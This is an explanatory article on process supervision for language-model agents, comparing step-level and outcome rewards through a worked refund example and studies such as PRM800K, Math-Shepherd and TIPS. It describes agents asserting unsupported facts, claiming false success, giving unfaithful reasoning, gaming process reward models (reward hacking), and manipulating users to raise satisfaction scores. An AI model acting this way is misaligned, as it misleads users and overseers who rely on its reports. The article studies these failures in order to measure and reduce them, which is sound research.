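# Process supervision: rewarding and checking the intermediate steps of language-model agents

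## Agents, rewards, and what a step can be judged for

In process supervision, a person, a program or another model scores the intermediate steps of a language model's work, either to train the model or to check it. Outcome supervision, the simpler alternative, scores only the result. Researchers developed process supervision mainly on mathematics problems, where a model writes out a solution line by line. They have since extended it to agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over several turns by calling tools and reading their output.

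Much of the interest in process supervision comes from the claim that rewarding steps makes a model's stated reasoning follow the evidence. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares step and outcome rewards for small models doing mathematics, gives a typical version in its review of earlier work. It says that feedback at each stage encourages "more faithful stepwise reasoning", though it can also make training unstable and the reasoning needlessly long. Both "step" and "faithful" have several meanings in this literature, and whether the claim is true could depend on which meanings are used.

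### Agents and their trajectories

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that acts on some of that text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent broadly, as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with multiple steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. A language model interacts with its environment through tool calls, which are short structured pieces of text containing, for instance, the name of a function and an order number. The surrounding software recognises the call, executes it and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes its next turn. Before it calls a tool or gives an answer, it usually writes some reasoning, known as its chain of thought.

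A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies mismatches between the agent's claim and the outcome, which it calls false success. It takes its data from a customer-service benchmark because the benchmark's completion labels do not depend on anything the agent wrote.

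### How a reward changes behaviour

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a developer has a trained language model attempt the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model draws each token from a probability distribution. A verifier, meaning any person, program or model that judges a step or a result, scores the attempts. An attempt's advantage is its score minus a baseline. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the baseline comes from the other attempts at the same task.

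*GEAR* (2026) formally describes the agent case. A trajectory τ is one long sequence of tokens, some from the model and some from its tools. At any point, the state is everything in the sequence so far, and the action is the model's next token. Tool results stay in the state because the model has to read them, but they are excluded from the training signal because the model did not write them. The whole trajectory receives a single outcome reward, R(τ), after the last token. A trajectory may contain thousands of tokens, and the reward has to be divided among them, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem.

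Suppose a customer bought a headset on 2 March and asks for a refund on 16 April, 45 days later. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, or within 60 for members. This customer is a member, so the correct result is a refund. An agent with access to the shop's order records, rules and membership list attempts the task four times.

| Run | What the agent does | Decision | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
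| A | Checks the order, the rules and the membership, and computes the days | Refunds | 1 |
| B | Asserts that the customer is a member without looking it up | Refunds | 1 |
| C | Looks up the membership but misreads the rules | Refuses | 0 |
| D | Never finds the order | Refuses | 0 |

The average reward is 0.5, so A and B have the same positive advantage, while C and D have the same negative one. Training makes the invented membership in Run B more likely, just as it makes the lookup in Run A more likely. It also makes the membership lookup in Run C less likely, although nothing was wrong with that step. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies both effects as faults of outcome rewards, which reinforce wrong steps that happen to end in a correct answer and penalize valid partial work. It adds that a lucky guess earns a reward while an honest refusal to answer often earns a penalty,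 which pushes models towards overconfidence.

Outcome rewards do penalize guessing in the long run, provided the training tasks include customers for whom the guess is wrong. Suppose nine in ten people who ask for a late refund are members. An agent that always assumes membership is then right nine times in ten, and an agent that checks gains only the remaining tenth, minus whatever it loses when a lookup goes wrong. Outcome rewards therefore encourage checking only weakly where guesses usually succeed.

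*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures on how often real runs look like B or C. Human experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). On the part drawn from τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service, 8.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect and 47.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. Successful runs there averaged 12.6 steps, or about one incorrect step per run. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to Run B, the agent accepts a customer's claim without calling the tool that could have verified it.

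*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) evaluated whole runs rather than individual steps. Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, handled refunds, exchanges and bookings in the retail and airline settings of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. The study then checked each run that the benchmark scored as a success for violations of procedure. It checked whether the agent followed the rules, described them accurately to the customer, did what it said it had done, and reported data that matched what it had retrieved, as well as how it treated the customer's wishes and questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check. The top of that range deserves some caution, because GPT-5 made the judgements that required interpretation, and a manual review of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark itself, such as contradictory reward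 signals.

### Scoring the steps instead

Process supervision scores the individual steps of a trajectory. A verifier that reads Run B step by step can mark down only the unverified membership. In Run C, it can credit the lookup and mark down the misreading. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a field-wide move from outcome reward models, which give one coarse signal for a long chain of thought, to process reward models (PRMs), which judge single steps.

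Outcome scores are still used because they are easy to obtain. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which proposes a way to build PRMs for agents, acknowledges that outcome labels are relatively easy to collect. A database query can show whether the refund went through, but there is no comparable check for whether a paragraph of reasoning was sound.

Anthropic's engineers advise against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. They say it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". This is sound advice against requiring a fixed sequence. An agent can correctly read the rules before or after the customer's order, but a verifier that accepts only one sequence would penalize one of these choices. The advice applies less to a verifier that checks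 whether each claim has a basis, regardless of sequence. The engineers' own example grader for a refund task checks both the outcome and the steps. It checks that the refund went through, but it also requires an identity check and assesses whether the agent's reply is based on the rules it fetched.

So the dispute is partly about what a verifier should assess in a step. A step can be good or bad in several ways, and a single score often covers more than one of them.

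### Four properties of a step

In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sorted the criteria in earlier work into four groups: groundedness in the given information, logical validity, coherence with earlier steps, and utility for reaching the answer. Coherence means that the preconditions of a step appear earlier in the text. It is the most subjective criterion, and many papers treat it as part of validity. The other three correspond closely to correctness, progress and evidence support below. Their scheme has no separate category for causal faithfulness, which needs one because the central claim about process supervision depends on it.

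A step is **correct** when its factual claims are true, its inferences and calculations are valid, and any tool call in it is well formed and permitted. Correctness depends on the facts, the shop's rules and arithmetic, regardless of what the agent had looked up. For example, "The purchase was 45 days ago" is correct, but "Members also have only 30 days", a possible form of the misreading in Run C, is incorrect.

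**Progress** is the change a step makes to the probability that the task will end in success. Let V(s) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues in its usual way from situation s. A step from s to s′ has progress V(s′) − V(s). In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trains PRMs on a related quantity, Q(s, a), the expected outcome reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual. Q measures the expected outcome after a step rather than the change the step makes, so a routine step in an almost finished task has a high Q but hardly any progress. Both quantities depend on which agent continues the task. A hint that rescues a weak model may not help a strong one that would have succeeded anyway. Lee and Hockenmaier also describe a stricter definition, under which a step makes progress if it belongs to a known correct solution. That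 works for a number puzzle with a short list of solutions but is hard to apply to a conversation with a customer.

A step has **evidence support** if its claims follow from the documents, tool results or rules available to the model at that point. Evidence support and correctness usually occur together, but a step can have one without the other. If the membership list is out of date, the step "the list shows that this customer is a member, so 60 days apply" is fully supported but leads to a false conclusion. Run B contains a correct but unsupported step, because the customer is a member but the agent had read nothing that showed this.

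**Causal faithfulness** means that written reasoning reports what actually led to the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. The simple test they derive from this is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If such edits hardly affect the answers, the written reasoning is weak evidence about how the model reached them. Reading the trajectory is in principle enough to judge correctness and evidence support, but not causal faithfulness, which depends on the model's computation.

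### Where the properties come apart

All four properties may well coincide in a run like A, so they are easy to treat as one. Four awkward steps show how a step can have some of the properties and lack others.

| Step | Correct? | Progress? | Evidence support? | Causally faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The headset has a one-year warranty", copied from the product page | Yes | None | Yes | Unknown |
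| "This customer is a member", with no lookup | Yes | Probably positive | No | Unknown |
| A search by email address that returns no order | Yes | Near zero or negative | Yes | Unknown |
| "The customer is a member, so 60 days apply", when the agent would have refunded anyway | Yes | None | Yes | No |

The statement about the warranty is true and the product page confirms it, but it has no bearing on a return. If the reward depended only on evidence support, an agent could earn it with any number of such sentences. Gui and colleagues close this gap with a verifier that passes a step only if the knowledge it uses belongs to the minimal set of evidence needed to answer the question, so a true but irrelevant step fails. This narrower test works on question-answering datasets whose designers know which documents matter. In an open-ended task, somebody would first have to decide what the minimal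 evidence is.

A verifier that estimates progress will give the unsupported membership claim a good score, even if its estimates are perfect. Once the agent has written that the customer is a member, it will probably apply the 60-day rule and issue the refund, which is the right result for this customer. The claim therefore raises the chance of success, which is what the verifier estimates. The outcome reward, from which progress scoring derives, also fails to penalize the invented fact here. Only a verifier that compares the claim with the record will detect that it is unsupported.

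Measurements on mathematics support this. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for PRMs that other researchers had trained from the same base model. Those trained on estimated chances of success were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on correctness labels. They also cite ProcessBench, a set of expert-annotated solutions to mathematics problems, where the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct final answer reached 51.8% on the olympiad-level portion. On a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, evaluators' scores for groundedness were only weakly correlated with their scores for validity.

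The timing of the judgement matters for the empty search. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has a 0.5 chance of success before it searches, because it sometimes gives up at this stage. Searching by email raises the expected chance to 0.6, but the search finds nothing because the customer used a different address, and the chance falls to 0.3. The step's progress is +0.1 if it is scored before the result and −0.2 if it is scored after. This problem hardly arises in mathematics, where writing a line has a known effect, but an agent, as Choudhury points out, acts on an environment whose responses it cannot list in advance.

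Fan and colleagues label such steps neutral. They give 0 to a reasonable action that has little or no effect on the task, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error, so that agents do not lose marks for necessary exploration. If the agent in Run D made one sensible search that came back empty, the search deserves no penalty. The refusal afterwards does, because failing to find an order does not show that the customer has no right to a refund, and the agent could have asked for an order number.

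The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect. An agent that in practice refunds every polite customer could produce a run that matches Run A word for word, with every sentence true and sourced in the record. An experimenter could expose the problem by changing the lookup result, and the sentence that reports it, to "not a member", leaving everything else in place and letting the agent continue. If it still refunds, the membership played no part. Reasoning can also be causally faithful but wrong, as in Run C if the misread rule led to the refusal. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a trace can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect, and they treat faithfulness and validity as separate targets for evaluation.

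Published step scores rarely measure a single property. Fan and colleagues give +1 only to steps that are factually correct and advance the task, and −1 to steps that misread tool outputs, fabricate evidence, break rules or repeat failures. These labels are sensible for judging general quality, but a rising average score does not by itself show whether a model has become more accurate, more efficient or more honest about its sources.

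Researchers use "faithfulness" both for support by evidence and for causal faithfulness. Lee and Hockenmaier document two senses of the word, a text's logical consistency with the query and previous steps, and its accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning. Gui and colleagues use it for agreement with evidence. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a different paper whose method is also named FaithRL, does the same and aims to reduce "faithfulness hallucinations" when small models answer questions from supplied documents. Cao and colleagues' "data faithfulness" is agreement with retrieved data. Nwadike and colleagues mean the causal property. If training makes steps more faithful in Gui and colleagues' sense, the text agrees better with the evidence, but this doesn't establish whether the text influenced the answer.

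### How large is a step?

All of this requires dividing the trajectory into steps, and there is no natural way to do so. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists four levels: the token, the segment (a meaningful span such as one reasoning step), the turn or tool-call cycle, and, where several agents collaborate, the individual agent. "Granularity" can refer to either the unit that the verifier judges or the unit over which training spreads the resulting credit. These can differ. For example, a verifier can judge a whole turn while the algorithm weights the turn's tokens unequally.

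Tokens are the finest unit and the one that training adjusts. *VETTA* (2026) includes a worked example from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp, and it succeeds in three turns by going to a desk, picking up the book and switching on the lamp. The method gives the turns advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875, then adds a correction for each token that averages zero over the turn. In the final command, the correction for "desklamp" is +0.421, for a total of 2.296. In the command that picks up the book, the corrections are +0.180 for "take" and −0.695 for "from". Since that turn's advantage is 2.348, the total for "from" is still about 1.65, so training makes it more likely, but less strongly than its neighbours.

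A token score can represent how much of the credit for a success a token should get, but it can't represent any of the four properties. The word "from" in the example can't be true or false, or supported or unsupported by a document, because these properties apply to claims and actions, which take at least a phrase to state.

Finer credit can also do worse than coarser credit. *ProCredit* (2026) rewards agents for measured progress on their tasks and tests the same signal at several levels of detail. Credit by turn beat credit by token by 8.3 percentage points of task completion for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 3.6 points for one with 9 billion. At 35 billion, the two were level. The token version spread each turn's reward linearly across its tokens and added no new information, so the result is evidence against diluting a signal, but not against token-level judgements that carry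 their own information.

A sentence is the smallest unit that normally contains a checkable claim. It is the obvious unit for judging evidence support, because a claim such as "this customer is a member" either has a source or does not. But a sentence can look bad in isolation and good in context. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that current models often write a wrong step and then correct it, and that existing metrics penalize the wrong step even though the correction is desirable. A single score per sentence also hides which words matter. In the refund case, whether "45 days have passed, which is within the limit" is correct depends on one number and one comparison. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a method for training on human preferences, addresses this by assigning reward in two stages. It first shares reward across sentences so that important ones don't receive too little, then concentrates it on the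 tokens that matter most within each sentence, on the argument that an even spread would dilute the signal.

Paragraphs keep an argument together with its corrections, but scoring each paragraph as one step averages over its sentences, so one with five sound sentences and one invented membership may get a respectable score. The boundaries are also partly accidental. Many systems split at blank lines, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn that where a model puts these depends on the formatting of its training data. Two models can therefore reason identically and have different numbers of steps. Some researchers have a language model do the segmentation instead, which yields more sensible units but adds another component that can make mistakes.

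For agents the usual unit is the turn, which covers the reasoning and the tool call that follows it. The environment responds once per turn, so there is something to check after each one, and irreversible actions such as payments happen at this level. Choudhury builds the formal description around turns, with one decision process over turns and a second, nested inside it, over the tokens of each turn. But treating the turn as a single unit hides how the agent's reasoning relates to its action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) criticizes existing step-level methods for not distinguishing reasoning tokens from action tokens within a step. In Run B, for example, one turn contains both the statement "this customer is a member" and the call that issues the refund. The refund is correct, but the reason given for it is unsupported. A high score for the turn would reward the unsupported claim,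 a low score would discourage a correct refund, and a middling score would not separate the two.

Steps of any size are also harder to judge when they depend on one another. The refund call in Run B is harmless by itself, but it rests on the unsupported claim before it. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, every later step that depends on a mistake also receives −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or turns to an unrelated subtask. The refund would therefore receive −1, whereas a verifier that judged each step independently would pass it. Either convention is acceptable, but they produce different error rates from the same trajectory, so figures from studies with different conventions are not directly comparable.

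### What the central claim requires

Rewarding steps would make a model's stated reasoning follow the evidence if three conditions were all met.

Judgements of steps have to be accurate, especially about whether the evidence supports each step. A verifier that estimated progress perfectly would still reward the guess in Run B, and one that scored whole turns often couldn't separate the guess from the refund. The judgements also have to be accurate in dull cases such as the fruitless search, or the model will learn to avoid looking things up.

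The model then has to respond to the reward by improving its steps. Training on a reward only makes high-scoring text more probable, and text can score well because it is better or because the verifier has a weakness. Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter agent against a PRM. The step reward kept rising, but after 400 training steps the success rate fell from 82% to 70%. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. A verifier that is accurate on the agent's current trajectories may therefore be inaccurate on those the agent produces after further training.

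Finally, the agent's answer has to depend on its written reasoning. Otherwise, training could fully meet its objective and still produce an agent that cites the right rule and membership record but makes its decisions on other grounds. Scoring the text of a step cannot rule this out, because the text would be the same either way. Ruling it out requires an intervention, such as changing the membership record and running the agent again.

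## Where judgements of steps come from

The first of these conditions, accurate judgements of steps, depends on who or what does the judging. Developers use human annotators, repeated continuations of the same attempt, other language models, and programs that can check a step exactly. People and continuations are too slow to score every step during training, so developers usually use them to label a training set, then train a PRM to predict those labels on new steps. The PRM learns the standard used to label the steps, along with any mistakes in the labels.

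### Human annotators

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the first step that contained a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This definition mainly measures correctness, but it also measures progress a little, because a true step that leads to a dead end counts as a mistake. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed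 too often or the problem was ambiguous, and kept 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

They reported final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contains at least one wrong step. One solution with a trace error calculates how many face masks somebody uses in two days. It contains the line "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct total of 12.

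| How the model learned | Verifier that chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with the process verifier | Process verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

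These results are usually summarised, accurately, as showing that the two kinds of supervision lead to similar answers but very different reasoning, with a trace error of 12.4% against 3.8%. Most of that gap, however, appears as soon as the model imitates human-written solutions, which is process supervision in a broad sense but involves no step scores. Replacing the outcome verifier with one trained on step labels only reduced trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, and the measurements are too noisy for a difference of that size to mean much. For instance, the 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if only one did.

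The outcome verifier did so well partly because it had learned to judge steps. Its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the outcome score, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

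Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4 before any training on human preferences), harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and they labelled steps as neutral, positive or negative. A neutral step was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. Any other step was negative, and for most of the project labellers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

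The researchers mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these, whereas labelling random solutions would have wasted much of the labellers' time on obvious errors. The researchers estimated from a simulation that this selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, so PRM800K has many convincing failures but fewer examples of a bad step in a successful attempt, which is the problem in Run B.

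To test the verifiers, the researchers had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem and let a verifier choose one. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. With 1,860 candidates per problem, the PRM chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, it did so for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote.

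These figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions, and the outcome verifier on many more of them. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, controlled experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers. They trained small verifiers on the same solutions, labelled either by step or by outcome. The verifiers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. This held even when the outcome labels also came from the large PRM, which could mark a solution as incorrect for bad reasoning even if its final answer was right.

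The study is good evidence that step labels produce better selectors of answers. It is weaker evidence for the central claim, because the researchers did not train the solution-writing model against the PRM, and they counted a choice as a success if its final answer was right. The experiment did not test the paper's claim that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". The progress part of the labels also hardly mattered. The researchers counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions, so the PRM was in effect predicting correctness, and the alternatives they tried changed the result by less than one percentage point.

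MATH has since become too easy to distinguish good verifiers from ordinary ones. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), an open model with 7 billion parameters scored 87.1% on it using a majority vote over eight attempts and no verifier. Researchers now also test directly whether a verifier can find errors. On ProcessBench, a verifier must identify the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that passes everything scores zero. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, given only a prompt, scored 87.9. The two models differ in more than their labels, but the gap is large enough that human labels are no longer the obvious way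 to train a verifier for mathematics. Human labels now serve mainly as the reference against which researchers test other sources of judgement, as in ProcessBench and, for agents, AgentProcessBench.

An annotator can in principle judge whether the evidence supports a step, as well as whether the step is correct, if the instructions ask for it and the record is available. This takes expert time, and longer or harder tasks take more of it. Someone who labels the refund runs has to read the shop's rules, the order and the whole conversation before judging a single step.

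### Repeated continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotator with repeated sampling, a technique known as Monte Carlo labelling. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. Let a₁, …, a_N be the answers from N continuations and a* the correct answer. The step then receives one of two labels:

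- soft label = (number of continuations with aⱼ = a*) / N
- hard label = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, and 0 otherwise

No person has to read the step. The researchers used eight continuations per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so the soft label estimates V, the chance of success from the situation after the step. The change in the soft label from before a step to after it estimates the step's progress.

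In an illustration with invented figures, eight continuations start just before the unsupported membership claim in Run B. Six end in the correct refund, and the other two apply the 30-day limit and refuse. Eight more start just after the claim. Because the trajectory now includes the claim that the customer is a member, all eight apply the 60-day limit and issue the refund.

| Starting point | Correct refunds | Soft label | Hard label |
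|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the claim | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Just after the claim | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |

The invented membership gets the highest possible label under either rule, and its estimated progress is +0.25. A real lookup could not score higher. If one lookup in eight failed for a technical reason and the agent then gave up, the lookup would score 0.875, and the invention would look like the better step. More continuations would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal that the membership is unsupported.

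If the customer had not been a member, all eight continuations after the claim would have issued a wrong refund, and the claim would have scored 0. But a PRM trained on both kinds of customer can't distinguish them, because the agent hasn't looked anything up in either case. If nine in ten customers are members, the PRM will learn to score the unsupported claim at about 0.9.

Eight continuations are also a small sample. If the true chance of success is 0.75 and the claim does not change it, all eight continuations will still succeed about one time in ten (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). A rise from six successes to eight may therefore be luck.

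To check their labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell as the number of continuations rose, probably because with enough attempts one will reach the right answer even from a wrong step. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more continuations. Larger models gave better labels, as did models that had already seen the questions in training.

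A PRM trained on these labels picked a correct solution from 256 candidates for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for a majority vote. It also did better than a PRM trained on PRM800K. The researchers attributed this to their dataset being four times as large, and to PRM800K containing solutions by GPT-4, which differed from those of the open models in the test.

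The method needs no annotators, but it takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 further attempts, most of them several steps long. For an agent, each continuation also has to start from a copy of the environment as it was at that step. A developer can copy an order database, but a simulated customer has to replace a real one who is halfway through a conversation.

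### What continuation labels teach a PRM

Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, first trained PRMs on continuation labels and were disappointed by the results. To find out why, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels and gave each resulting PRM two tests. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM chooses one of eight solutions and scores a point if that solution's final answer is right. ProcessBench tests whether the PRM can locate errors. The model judge in the comparison was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model prompted to check each step.

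| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the new data, the PRM trained on continuation labels was the best at selecting answers but poor at detecting errors. The one trained on human labels detected errors best, and did so from the fewest samples. The differences in the best-of-8 column are small, and a plain majority vote beat all four PRMs, at 66.2%. Still, the table helps explain why Math-Shepherd's automatic labels had seemed better than human ones. That comparison counted correct final answers, which continuation labels predict.

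Results also depended on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the new continuation data was the best of the four, with an F1 of 74.0. On Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, it located the first error in only 12.1% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged errors in 45.6% of the correct ones. A model that continues a hard problem often fails even after a good step and can recover from a bad one, so good steps can be labelled bad and bad steps good. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuation labels turn a PRM into a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should determine whether the current step is correct.

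ProcessBench also contains solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the mathematical counterpart of Run B. The largest group is 259 solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%. Several published PRMs seemed hardly to judge the process, since in more than 40% of the solutions they scored, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer.

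As a remedy, the researchers kept a solution for training only if the continuations and the model judge agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on it detected errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. In a case like Run B, the continuations would pass the membership claim and a good judge would flag it, so the filter would discard the example. If the judge also missed the problem, the example would stay in the training set as a sound run. In mathematics the damage appears to be limited, because the final 7-billion-parameter PRM found the error in 56.0% of those 259 solutions. It had presumably learned what a wrong step looks like from failed attempts, but an unsupported claim that is usually true would appear in far fewer of them.

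### Models that reason before they judge

A model judge needs only a prompt, and the prompt determines which property it measures. A developer can have the judge assess evidence support by supplying the order records and asking whether every claim has a source, or correctness by asking whether the mathematics is right. This makes model judges the most flexible of the automatic sources, but they can make the same kinds of mistake as the model they are checking.

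Early PRMs read a solution once and output a number after each step, without writing out any reasoning. Many newer verifiers check the steps in a written chain of thought before they label them. In one example, a solution states that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and concludes that 0 raised to an enormous power is also 1. The verifier writes that the rule is true, but that the zero in this expression is the base, not the exponent. It therefore marks both the step and the answer that depends on it as invalid.

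*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision). It follows up an accidental result of the DeepMind study, in which an outcome verifier learned to recognise good steps. A model reads a problem and a candidate solution, then writes a chain of thought, a label for every step and a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody checks the step labels, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a response. A correct verdict therefore also reinforces the reasoning and step labels that came with it. If careful checking tends to produce correct verdicts, training should make it more common.

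The paper gives a lower bound for this effect. Let Y be the true step labels, D the true outcome, Z the verifier's written reasoning, R what the verifier has already worked out internally before it writes anything, and Pₑ its rate of wrong verdicts. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the written reasoning contains about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the verifier reasons, H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's remaining errors, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the correctness of every step were known. The bound is useful if the verdict requires reasoning, the verifier is usually right, and the validity of the steps nearly determines the outcome.

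Suppose, again with invented figures, that the outcome is equally likely to be right or wrong before the verifier reasons (1 bit) and that one verdict in ten is wrong (0.47 bits). In mathematics, where sound steps almost always lead to a right answer, the last term might be 0.1, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. In an agent task with a last term of 0.6, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. Even a high bound does not guarantee that the verifier can locate an error, because reasoning that established only that some step was wrong would already contain the required information. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether TIPS teaches a model to find the wrong step.

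In mathematics, a model can clearly learn to judge steps from outcome labels alone. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome, and its ProcessBench F1 rose from 60.3 to 85.2. It outperformed GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), which were only prompted, but remained below o1-mini. Two earlier methods that also learn step scores from outcome labels, but without written reasoning, reached only 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 solutions. The reasoning appears to be essential. Training improved a related model's F1 by 13.9 points when it reasoned first, but by only 0.7 when it output labels directly. The reasoning also accounts for most of the compute needed to run the model, since responses averaged about 1,829 tokens with it and 48 without.

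As training continued, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became better at predicting whether a solution was wrong, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had learned a shortcut for judging solutions. A version of the same model previously trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved at both tasks. They advise starting from a model that already reasons well, and stopping training when verdicts no longer improve and responses start getting shorter.

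The gains on agent tasks were smaller. AgentProcessBench measures how often a verifier finds the first incorrect step of a trajectory. TIPS raised the average rate across the benchmark's four parts from 43.7% to 49.1% for the best model, and by 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points for two others. On the customer-service part, the best model went from 43.6% to 50.4%. One model fell from 56.8% to 53.6% on a question-answering part. Even after training, the verifiers missed the first error in about half of the trajectories. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

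For Run B, training could even reward a verifier for overlooking the unsupported membership claim. The correct verdict is that the run succeeded, so a verifier that noticed the problem and therefore judged the run a failure would lose its reward. A verifier could learn to flag the claim and still predict success, but nothing in the reward encourages it to do so.

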